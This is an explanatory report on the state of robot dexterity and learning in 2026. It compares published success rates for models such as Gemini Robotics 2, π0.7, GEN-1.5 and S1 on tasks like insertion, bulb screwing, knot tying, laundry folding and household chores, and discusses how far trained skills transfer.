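Those scores come from a VLA called Gemini Robotics 2. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes it controlling Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, and the Franka Duo, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers. Humanoid.Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives eleven success rates from Google DeepMind's own charts. The same trained version controlled all the robots. Kitting, one of the gripper tasks, means collecting the items for a job and laying them out.

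| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a bin bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
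| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | Kitting with varied tools | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, grippers | General pick-and-place | 74.2% |

The five SharpaWave scores are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts at each task. With 25 attempts, a score of 36% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 55%, so the scores don't reliably rank the four harder tasks. But the gap between unscrewing a bulb and screwing one in is much too large to be due to chance.

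### Insertion

To plug in a cable, a robot needs to know the position and angle of both the plug and the socket, and keep sideways forces low while it pushes. If the plug has a clearance c and goes in to a depth d, it can tilt by only about c/d radians before it jams. With 0.2 mm of clearance and a depth of 12 mm, that is about one degree.

A camera may not measure the angle accurately enough, and the plug can also twist in the gripper. A robot can instead work by touch, as people do in the dark. It slides the plug along the surface until the edge drops into the opening, then adjusts the angle until the resistance falls. To do this, it must sense force, or at least infer it from how the plug moves.

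Robots can insert rigid connectors reliably when they work slowly. Rivière and Denain cite a robot that inserted four types, including USB sticks and HDMI plugs, with 100% success. Each insertion took 27 seconds, or about 133 an hour if the robot ran continuously.

A connector on a flexible cable is harder to handle because the cable twists and sags. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug such connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability and at human speed. If a pack needed ten connections, a 99% success rate for each would leave a fault in almost one pack in ten, unless the robot noticed its mistakes and tried again. A repair shop would be harder for the robot because, unlike a battery factory, it can't keep its connectors and sockets the same all day.

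Rivière and Denain set a harder test, in which a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside a desktop computer, which must then start normally. They knew of no robot that had attempted it by February 2026. A robot running an earlier DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, had plugged in power, USB and network cables, but only on the outside of a computer. Inside the case, the robot's hand takes up much of the space and blocks the camera's view, and the cables have to pass through narrow gaps.

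Small household objects pose similar problems. The American company Skild AI showed a robot putting wireless earphones into their charging case at no more than a third of human speed. The magnets in the case probably helped, but the robot also corrected earphones it had misaligned. Skild AI didn't show the robot working with a different case. Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key.

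Insertion scores range from 50%, for the plug in the Toyota tests described earlier, to 100% for the four rigid connectors. Much of the difference is probably due to how thoroughly engineers prepared each robot for particular parts. Such preparation can be worthwhile in a factory, but Rivière and Denain point out that a purpose-built machine will outperform a general robot that has learned only one insertion.

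### Laces, knots and bags

Unlike a plug, a shoelace has no fixed shape. The robot has to find its tip and keep track of which strand crosses over which, often while its own fingers hide the crossing. It also has to keep the lace taut enough for a loop to hold, without pulling the loop shut. Because the lace bends, the tip folds over when it touches the eyelet if the robot grips it several centimetres from the end. The robot has to hold the lace close to the tip, push it through, let go and catch it on the other side.

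ByteDance's GR-RL system threads laces through eyelets with 83% success, taking about five times as long as a person. A DeepMind robot has laced shoes, taking about four times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain think these skills could carry over to other shoes, since most laces are alike, but neither company has shown this.

Robots do worse at tying things than at threading a lace. Apollo 2 tied a bin bag in 44% of attempts. By November 2026, with a newer model, it could also tie a bow, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. That was a demonstration, so it is evidence that the hands can tie a bow, but not of how often they succeed.

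To close a ziplock bag, a robot must line up two thin plastic ridges and squeeze them together along their whole length. Missing a few millimetres leaves the bag open. Parada cites bag sealing as an example of the model's delicate control, though Apollo 2 failed at it more than half the time.

### Tools and screws

When a robot uses a tool, the important contact happens at the tool's tip, not at the fingers. The robot has to know where the tip is and how hard it is pressing, and notice if the handle starts to slip.

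Leverage makes a held tool more likely to slip. If a knife sticks out 15 cm from the hand and its tip presses on bread with 5 newtons, the force twists the handle with a torque of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 newton-metres. A human fist can resist this with two opposing forces of about 9 newtons each, about 8 cm apart. A gripper whose pads cover only 2 cm of the handle needs about 38 newtons at each end of the pads. This makes it difficult for a gripper to make a peanut butter sandwich, even though the bread and the spread are soft.

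Apollo 2 succeeded in 32% of attempts with a dustpan, which collects dirt only while its front edge stays flat against the floor. Hammering adds speed and a jolt on every blow. Humanoids struggled to hammer nails at the August 2026 games in Beijing, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026).

Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the threads and judge when the bulb is tight. A tight bulb looks much like one that needs another quarter turn. The robot also has to regrip the bulb several times as it screws it in. When it unscrews a bulb, the threads are already engaged, and a camera can show when the bulb comes free. Changing a bulb requires both steps, so if success at each were independent, Apollo 2 would succeed about 33% of the time (0.92 × 0.36).

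Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* names recognising when a task is done as one of the hardest problems in robotics, with tightening a bulb and tying a bin bag as examples. ER 2 is a companion model that plans longer jobs and checks progress. DeepMind tests it by having it judge from video which fifth of a task the robot has reached. Such checks are useful for tying a bag, where progress is visible, but probably less useful for tightening a bulb, where the last bit of progress is mostly a matter of force.

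### Assembly

Assembling furniture combines insertion and tool use with planning. The robot has to work out the order of the steps and hold one part steady while it fastens another. Errors also carry over, since a panel fixed 2 mm out of place can misalign the next set of holes.

Rivière and Denain's test for furniture assembly requires a robot to build an IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes, without having trained on that model. The closest attempt they found was by a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, which held planks in position for a simple shelf while a person put in all the screws. It handled only one type of plank, and the final plank had special handles for the robot to grip. They rated furniture assembly as early research, the lowest of their five stages.

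Even good insertion scores would not be enough for furniture assembly. For a piece with 20 dowels and screws, a robot that placed each one correctly 89.6% of the time would place all 20 correctly in only 11% of attempts.

### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved

DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, just over three months after Gemini Robotics 2. The company tested it on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026).

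These are relative gains, so they don't give the success rate for any task. If they applied to screwing in a bulb, the rate would rise from 36% to between 47% and 72%. They can't apply to every task in the table, since a 30% gain would push any task that starts above 77% past 100%. The improvement must therefore come largely from tasks that often failed before. The gain in speed is smaller, so a task that took the robot five times as long as a person would still take about four times as long.

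Part of the training used about 5,000 hours of touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026). It is unclear how much this data helped, because DeepMind also used thousands of simulated trials and new demonstrations. The model runs on cloud servers, so commands reach the robot with a delay, which is a particular drawback when an object starts to slip.

In a factory trial at Mercedes-Benz, robots using the model sorted parts with 96% success, well above most scores for Gemini Robotics 2. According to UA.News, Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. The trial is an example of choosing accuracy, since the robots repeated one job after a few weeks of extra training.

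### The Humanoid Olympics

A weakness of company tests is that the company picks the tasks. In September 2025 an outsider, Holson, set 15 everyday tasks in five events in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and demonstrated them himself. He offered medals for uncut, normal-speed videos of general-purpose robots doing the tasks autonomously within ten times his own time.

Holson thought folding laundry suited the robots of 2025 unusually well because they could do it by opening and closing a simple gripper, with little force and a precision of 1 to 3 cm. He chose tasks that would need more force, finer movement or a sense of touch. Asterisks mark the ten tasks that Physical Intelligence had demonstrated by December 2025, about three and a half months later.

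| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob | Self-closing push door | Self-closing pull door* |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt* | Turn a sock inside out* | Hang up a dress shirt |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels* | Make a peanut butter sandwich* | Use a key* |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog waste bag* | Peel an orange |
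| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge* | Clean peanut butter off the gripper* | Wash a greasy pan* |

Physical Intelligence used robots with two-fingered grippers and fine-tuned its existing model on each task. Fine-tuning for the sock task took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, according to Understanding AI.

The robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts, but their average progress through the tasks was 72%, so many failures came after the robot had completed much of the task. The company applied the same fine-tuning to a standard vision-language model with no earlier training on robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. A few hours of examples were therefore enough only because the robots' model had already learned a lot about handling objects.

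The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. A 52% success rate means about two attempts for each finished job. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the robot would need roughly 8 to 19 times as long as a person to finish a job, plus any time someone spent resetting the scene.

Some of the tasks were also easier than Holson had intended. Physical Intelligence used fixed arms for several of them, and its robot picked the keys up from a table, whereas in the original task someone drops them into the robot's hand. The company didn't count its peeled orange, because the robot had used a tool. The robot couldn't hang up the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve.

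Even so, robots completed nearly all the tasks in three months, when Holson had expected it to take about 18. Other teams, including the robotics group IHMC, won some of the remaining medals. IHMC's robot got through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. When Holson created the games, he thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American.

In January 2026, Holson published 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. He described the robots of the time as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", but patience doesn't help with many of the new tasks. For example, an egg thrown at 45 degrees from three feet away is in the air for only about 0.4 seconds, and a robot that swings a hammer at a tenth of a person's speed may not drive the nail in at all.

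Other tasks on the new list need nimble fingers, such as sorting a hand of cards while holding it, or opening a granola bar. Some need strength and reach. The gold-medal task in the bedroom event is putting on a duvet cover, and the robot has 46 minutes to do it.

Around the start of September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new tasks. The nearest result may be from Figure, whose robots made beds in unfamiliar homes in the September trials. To win Holson's bronze medal, a robot also has to handle two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows in one uncut video. The contrast with the first list suggests that developers can quickly teach a robot a slow task that lasts a few minutes, but still struggle with speed, strength and movement within the hand.

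### Grippers or hands?

Physical Intelligence's robots used a spray bottle and opened a dog waste bag with two-fingered grippers. Holson had expected the spray bottle to need a separately controlled finger, and he doubted that most robot hands could make the movement that opens the bag. These results make it harder to say which jobs need a five-fingered hand.

A degree of freedom is one independent way a mechanism can move. A simple gripper has one, opening and closing, while the SharpaWave hand has 22. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists recent Chinese hands with 13 and 21, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) includes an unreleased hydraulic hand with 27.

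A robot hand's extra joints let the robot turn an object within one hand. To change its hold on a key, a gripper has to put the key down, push it against something or pass it to the other gripper. As of January 2026, nobody had claimed Holson's medal for the one-handed version of the key task. Fingers can also share the load on a tool handle, which makes it easier to resist the leverage of a knife or hammer.

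Hands with more joints are harder to control, though. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with a 22-degree-of-freedom hand on one arm and a large two-fingered gripper on the other, and he used the gripper for most remote-controlled tasks. Teleoperators still find it difficult to do much more with a robot's fingers than open and close them, so their demonstrations give a model few examples of fingers moving separately, however many joints the hand has.

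Complex hands also have more parts that can break. Motors strong enough to drive every joint are hard to fit inside a hand, so some designs, such as the Tesla Optimus hand, use cables to move the fingers. Holson found it difficult to keep these cables at the right tension. If every joint were equally likely to fail, a hand with 22 joints would break down about 22 times as often as a gripper with one. It would also cost more. Hindustan Times notes that a dexterous hand may be unnecessary where simple pincers are enough, and the Reflex humanoid it describes has pincers.

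The SharpaWave has an array of touch sensors, but Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robot hands can't match the sensitivity of human ones. People can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. To do the same, a robot hand would need better sensors, and software that can interpret their signals.

Gemini Robotics 2 scored much higher with grippers than with SharpaWave hands, but on different tasks. Humanoid.Guide interprets the scores as a widening gap between reliable grippers and fragile hands, though the difficulty of the tasks may explain more of the difference than the type of hand does. The five SharpaWave scores average 49%, close to the 52% that Physical Intelligence's grippers achieved on Holson's list. A fair comparison would test grippers and hands on the same tasks, with the same amount of training data.

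The same question arises over The Economist's statement, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* was similarly advertising "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had written that the company was still working towards this, and a colleague, Kanishka Rao, had called true dexterity a distant goal, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026).

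The Economist's statement is plausible if dexterity means the number of joints and how far and fast they move, but the task results contradict it if dexterity means being able to do what human hands do. Almost any adult can seal a bag or screw in a bulb nearly every time. The two bulb scores suggest that the joints are not the main problem. Turning a bulb clockwise takes much the same finger movements as turning it anticlockwise, so a hand that can unscrew one 92% of the time can make most of the movements needed to screw one in. It fails mainly because its sensing and control are not good enough, and extra joints would not improve them.

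## How robots learn tasks, and how far the skills carry over

Better sensing and control come largely from training, and robots are usually much better at tasks they have trained on than at new ones. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) reports tests of a VLA that Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. The robots often succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks, but in only 60% to 80% when the task was new, or new to that type of robot. The second figure matters more for a general-purpose robot, which will regularly face tasks it hasn't trained on.

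### How a VLA is built

Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text to recognise objects and follow instructions. They then train it on robot recordings, which pair camera images and joint positions with the movements that came next. π0.7, for example, combines a four-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 with an 860-million-parameter network that generates movements (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Its training data came from many kinds of robot, first-person videos of people, and web material such as questions about images.

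Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded movements as likely as possible:

maximise E[log P(a | o, C)]

Here P(a | o, C) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded movements a, given the recent images and joint positions o and the instructions C. E is the average over all the recordings.

π0.7 starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps into one complete movement. If half the people it learns from reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, it can pick either side, whereas a model that averaged their movements would send the robot straight into the cup.

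Rivière and Denain report that some companies start from other material, with 1X building on models that generate video, Skild AI on huge numbers of simulations, and Generalist on recordings of physical work. All of them are betting that broad training produces better robots than training from scratch on each task.

### Moving in short bursts

π0.7 plans 50 steps of movement at a time, which is one second for most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new burst based on newer images. Calculating a burst takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime.

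This makes movements smooth but reactions slow. With 25-step bursts, the robot may take about 0.6 seconds to react to something that happens just after its cameras take their images, which is longer than the 0.43 seconds a glass takes to fall from a 90 cm counter to the floor.

For longer jobs, many VLAs work at two levels. The model in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) turns "clean the bedroom" into a next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movements for that step. π0.7 can also use pictures of the goal. A separate image model draws what the cameras should see a few seconds later. These pictures can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how to grip a fridge handle. Each set takes 1.25 seconds to draw on four H100 GPUs, and the robot requests a new set at least every four seconds.

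### Learning from practice

Demonstrations mostly show people doing a task well, so a robot that only copies them learns little about recovering from its own mistakes. A crooked grasp, for example, can put it in a position that no recording contains. Developers can address this by training the real robot with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used to teach robots to walk. People can also step in when something goes wrong, and their corrections become further training data. Practice on a real robot is much slower than in simulation, because each attempt happens in real time and uses up supplies such as coffee.

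Physical Intelligence used this method to train π*0.6, announced in November 2025. The company says the model can double a robot's throughput (successful completions per hour) on tasks such as making espresso, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025). Throughput can double because the robot fails less, works faster or both, so the figure doesn't show how much more reliable the robot became.

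Practice also produces many clumsy and failed attempts, which developers have often filtered out. Ai and colleagues kept them, but labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they ask for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without labels worse, while the model trained with labels kept improving. Physical Intelligence credits this training recipe more than the network's design, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

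π0.7, a single model, roughly matched the separate versions of π*0.6 that had practised making espresso, doing laundry and building boxes, and it finished more boxes and difficult laundry per hour. This shows that one model can take over skills that several others acquired, but not that robots can skip practice, since π0.7 learned partly from recordings of the other models practising.

### What pretraining adds

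In the largest test of pretraining, the Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model, fine-tuned on each task, with models trained on a single task. Rivière and Denain report that across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated runs, the pretrained model did as well as or better than the single-task models on nearly all tasks. The number of runs makes this much stronger evidence than most robot studies provide. It shows that pretraining is a good starting point, but because the pretrained model also received examples of each task, it doesn't show that pretraining can replace training on the task.

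Pretraining's advantage may disappear when examples are plentiful. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* cites 2026 research in which models trained from scratch matched a pretrained model's best performance once they had enough data covering the task. With only a few hours of examples, as in Physical Intelligence's Humanoid Olympics tests, pretraining made a very large difference. The two findings are compatible if pretraining mainly reduces the number of examples a robot needs. In that case, a factory that runs one job for years could do without pretraining, but a household robot would still need it, because nobody will record thousands of examples of every chore in every home.

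### Five kinds of transfer

How far a skill carries over depends on what has changed since training.

| What is new | Example | Evidence that skills transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Different lighting or another table | Strong for the best models |
| Object | Another jar | Good for similar objects, weak for those that work differently |
| Place | An unfamiliar kitchen | Good after training in about 100 places |
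| Robot body | Longer, heavier arms | Promising, but from few tests, all with simple grippers |
| Task | Using an air fryer for the first time | Moderate for short tasks, weak for long ones without help |

Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding AI that getting robots to cope with a different background is basically solved, at least for his company. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, Generalist showed a robot putting a phone into its box and taking it out again, without having trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Other models are more fragile, as the bin-picking tests described earlier showed.

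Training on web images and text helps robots handle new objects. When Physical Intelligence told robots running π0.5 to put unfamiliar kinds of object in a drawer, the robots succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 74% for a version trained without web data. But moving an object requires only recognising it and finding a grip. Florence doubts that skills carry over as easily when an object works differently, for example if a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is given a backpack with buckles.

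How well a robot works in new places depends most on the variety of places it trained in. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, along with data from other robots and the web, then tested it in homes it had never seen. The model performed better as the number of training locations grew. With about 100, it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes themselves, so unfamiliar surroundings caused few of the remaining failures.

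In full cleaning jobs, π0.5 completed 83% of the individual steps, such as putting one dish in the sink. At that rate, a robot would complete all the steps of a five-step job only 39% of the time. Training π0.5 without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes lowered the rate per step to 57%.

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could carry shirt folding over to a different robot. They had recorded examples on a pair of light arms, then ran the model on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The robot folded the shirt in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who had also never folded a shirt with the UR5e. The people who recorded the examples had tilted the lighter grippers, but the robot gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms.

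That comparison slightly favors the robot, since the operators had three attempts each and no warm-up, and people improve with practice. With about 30 human attempts, the true difference could also be 15 points or more in either direction. The result is still useful because collecting examples on light arms is easier and cheaper. It is weaker evidence about transfer from grippers to five-fingered hands, which move very differently.

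### New tasks

A robot can perform a new task by combining skills it already has. The π0.7 model pressed down the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped headphones and spun a desk fan, although nobody had collected robot data for any of these tasks. Its training recordings showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, but it could do the reverse when told to. Earlier models often repeated the familiar routine regardless of the instruction.

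For longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot needed a person to give it instructions one step at a time, like "open the air fryer". According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), its success rate with the air fryer was 5% without guidance and 95% with it. Ai and colleagues then used the spoken instructions to train the part of the model that chooses the next step. After that, the robot did the new tasks roughly as well on its own as it had with guidance, and nobody had to record any movements.

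It is hard to tell how new these tasks were. The training data included similar appliances in videos of people and in other groups' robot recordings, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such a large collection may contain other related skills that went unnoticed. This hardly matters to an owner as long as the robot does the job, but it matters more for predicting what the robot will manage next, because a success that depended on similar recordings is weak evidence that the robot can do tasks for which none exist.

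### Is one demonstration enough?

In August 2026, two companies announced models that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration. The demonstration goes into the model's input, like an example in a chatbot's prompt, without changing its parameters.

| | GEN-1.5 (Generalist) | S1 (Skild AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 3 to 12 seconds of movement and sensor data | One video, which can show a person |
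| Tasks | Ten short ones, such as opening a jar or a zip | Unseen tasks, with demonstrations of up to ten minutes |
| Success rate | 59% of attempts | 66% of individual steps |
| Human help | None reported | A person steps in after failures so that testing can continue |

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* calls the 59% average modest and skills learned this way more brittle than fine-tuned ones. The average rose to 83% after ten small adjustments to the model's parameters, using five minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task. Earlier robot models could take tens of thousands of adjustments.

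The S1 tasks are much more ambitious and include potting a plant, cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. For the plant, the robot started work 11 minutes after a person began recording the demonstration. But the 66% success rate is an average per step, and these tasks have dozens of steps. If steps succeeded independently, a robot would complete even 12 in a row less than 1% of the time. S1 often retries after a mistake, so its real chances are better, but Skild AI doesn't report how often it completes a whole task without help.

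One demonstration is therefore enough for a robot to make a reasonable attempt at a task, but not to do it unattended. That is already valuable to a developer. Skild AI trained a similar model that takes instructions in words, which needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match what S1 achieved with one. With no demonstrations, it completed only 9% of the steps. That 9% probably understates what instructions in words can do in general, since π0.7 scored 60% to 80% on new tasks, although many of those were shorter and simpler.

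### Memory and planning

Many jobs require a robot to remember things it can no longer see. A robot making coffee has to keep track of how many scoops it has added, because one scoop more or less looks much the same. Understanding AI reports that a robot's sensors can produce up to a terabyte of data a day, so keeping every image isn't practical. GEN-1.5 has a 30-second memory, and a demonstration uses up part of it. Physical Intelligence's memory system keeps recent images and compresses older events into text, which gives a robot up to 15 minutes of memory.

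That covers making a sandwich but not assembling kitchen cabinets, which can take a person hours. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, thinks robotics companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes. He expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning. A language model would choose the next step, and a VLA would carry it out. Figure has already connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of use, according to Rivière and Denain, and Elon Musk has described a similar role for the Grok model in Tesla's Optimus.

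*Understanding AI* questions whether planning and doing can be separated so cleanly, because people often change their plans in response to what they learn while working. A robot that opens the dishwasher and finds it full of clean plates has to empty it first. A planner can handle that if the VLA reports what it found. It is harder when the information comes from the movement itself, such as a screw turning too easily because the hole is stripped. The VLA would have to recognise that this matters and put it into words.

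### Language models at the controls

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how well general language models control robots, with and without a VLA. The models first moved a simulated arm directly in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. Judging position was a large part of the problem. When the researchers added a cursor that showed the distance to any point in the image, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

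Speed is an even bigger obstacle for legged robots, which need about 83 commands a second to stay balanced. The language models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while the models worked. Even with these pauses, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

The language models did far better when a VLA proposed each movement and they could accept, change or replace it. But on 40 standard tasks, every combination did worse than the VLA alone, because the language models overruled good proposals. On three new tasks that the VLA could never complete by itself, some of the stronger models had some successes. This supports Gervet's division of labour for unfamiliar jobs, provided the planner doesn't interfere when the VLA is doing well.

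Planning was also unreliable. With a map and no camera, the models could guide a four-legged robot along a short L-shaped corridor after some practice. On a longer course, two of the strongest models failed every time, even after 20 practice runs. With a real robot and a camera, no model completed a lap of the office corridors. Some missed turns, and others lost track of whether they had already turned.

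A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did better in a different test. Artificial Analysis (2026) lets language models practise with a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, then tests them on ten household and industrial tasks. Astra came first in the November results, reported by Laurente-Ticong, completing 61 of 100 attempts. The robots and tasks differed from Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the two scores how much the models themselves improved.

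### Will more data be enough?

Companies that are scaling up their training expect the approach that worked for chatbots to work for robots. Generalist trained GEN-1.5 for more than eight months, and the model's errors in predicting the next movement kept falling. The company says it can't yet see where the improvement will level off. Skild AI trained models on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data and found that success on new tasks kept rising with more data. It rose much faster with video demonstrations than with instructions in words.

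Even these companies don't claim that volume alone is enough. Skild AI spends three times as much on quality control as on collecting data. Variety matters too. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 became much worse at new tasks, but removing a random fifth did far less harm.

Critics such as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think the approach is missing something more basic. LeCun has long argued that machines need a world model, an internal model that predicts the consequences of their actions. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. The image model that draws goals for π0.7 is a simple step in this direction. It was crucial when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of the task in its recordings. But the image model learned from large collections of images and video, so its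 success also supports the case for more data.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in August 2026 that the next leap will come from systems that keep learning from the world they work in, not from more human-made data. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* suggests that GEN-1.5 makes this idea less theoretical. But GEN-1.5 is weak support for it, because the model learned its general abilities from human-made data and loses a demonstrated skill once the demonstration leaves its 30-second memory. Practice on real robots, as with π*0.6, is closer to what Sutton described.

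There is stronger evidence that scaling widens the range of tasks robots can do than that it makes them reliable. Skild AI's model, which takes instructions in words, had a success rate of 66% per step after about 380 demonstrations of a new task and 86% after 2,000, so roughly five times the data cut the failure rate from 34% to 14%. If failures kept falling at that pace, reaching a 1% failure rate would take about 280,000 demonstrations of each task. Developers can evidently do better on simple tasks, since Generalist reports success rates above 99% for its previous model, GEN-1, after further training on them. But the company says some jobs will need more than 99%, according to The Robot Report, and no published result comes close to that on a task the robot has never trained for.

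## Household chores, one by one

Robots that vacuum floors or mow lawns are common in homes, although each does only one job. Robots that fold laundry, make beds or load dishwashers are still mostly in laboratories and trials. The best of them folded identical napkins with 99.4% success, but a robot tidying unfamiliar living rooms picked up all the toys only 40% of the time.

### Why vacuums and mowers succeeded

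Vacuuming is almost entirely navigation. The robot only has to drive over a crumb, without recognising or gripping it. The machine is low and light, so it can bump into a chair leg without harm, and it can stop anywhere if something goes wrong. A robot mower has similar advantages, since it works in one fixed area and the grass grows slowly.

These machines can also do a job badly and still be useful. If a vacuum misses a random 10% of the floor on each run, the chance that it misses a particular spot three runs in a row is 0.1%. It will keep missing places it can't reach, such as a corner behind the sofa, but the owner can tolerate that. Most other chores leave less room for error because some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be corrected on the next run.

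Owners of robot vacuums do part of the work by picking up cables and toys before the vacuum starts. A tidying robot can't rely on this help, because picking things up is the task it is meant to do.

Rivière and Denain expect the $10 billion market for cleaning and mowing robots to double within five years. They think its size suggests strong demand for robots that could do more, and that many people would pay around $20,000 for one that folded laundry and cleaned with over 90% reliability. The popularity of much cheaper machines is only weak evidence that people would pay that much, but the 90% threshold is a useful standard for judging the chores below.

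### Six chores compared

Rivière and Denain gave their verdicts in February 2026. The last column adds later results, including some from the sections above.

| Chore | Verdict in February | Speed | Main gap in February | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Validated in lab | 60% of human speed for napkins, a fifth for towels at home, a tenth or less for jeans | Commercial work with mixed clothing | Four towels folded and put away in 62% of trials in unfamiliar homes |
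| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow, with videos sped up as much as tenfold | Succeeding at the first try | Beds made in 67% of trials in unfamiliar homes |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | About 40% slower than a person with dishes | One robot doing the whole job | Little change |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | 40% to 60% of human speed | Pasta, salad and learning new recipes | Pancakes after one video demonstration, with human help |
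| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | At least half human speed | Unfamiliar plants and rooms | Little change |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | About a tenth of human speed | Removing the bag from an indoor bin and closing it | A humanoid tied a bag in 44% of laboratory attempts |

Rivière and Denain argue that in a home, the range of things a robot can handle matters more than its speed, because people buy new pans, change their duvets and move the furniture. An owner would not want to retrain the robot each time.

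### Laundry

The robotics company Dyna has the best evidence that a robot can fold cloth for long periods. Its DYNA-1 model folded more than 850 napkins in a continuous 24-hour run with no human interventions and a 99.4% success rate, which means about five bad folds. If the napkins were independent trials, the true failure rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.4%, but a single run can't show how the robot would do on another day or with other napkins.

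Rivière and Denain estimate that the robot works at roughly 60% of a person's speed. It folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, which would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin. That is slow for a simple fold, so either the fold was elaborate or the 60% figure leaves out some of the time between folds.

Dyna's robots then folded over 200,000 towels in three months for ten commercial clients of a business called Monster Laundry. About 99% passed the quality check. At roughly 2,200 towels a day, a single robot working 20 hours a day would have to fold one every 33 seconds, three times the napkin pace, so Dyna must have made its robots much faster or used several. This is stronger evidence than the napkin run because customers were waiting for the towels. However, it is weaker evidence of autonomy, since a towel can pass inspection after someone has helped the robot.

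Towels change shape like any other cloth and, according to Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, have no single correct place to grip. A commercial laundry removes much of the remaining difficulty because its towels are flat rectangles in a few standard sizes, all folded the same way and put on the same pile. Once the robot has found two corners, it can estimate where the other two are.

Physical Intelligence reported that its robots successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95% of the time and harder items such as jeans 75% of the time. They could fold button-up shirts only if someone had already buttoned them, and an inside-out T-shirt took them about 20 times as long as it would take a person. At those success rates, a load of 15 T-shirts and shorts and five pairs of jeans would leave about two items for the owner to refold, which many people would accept.

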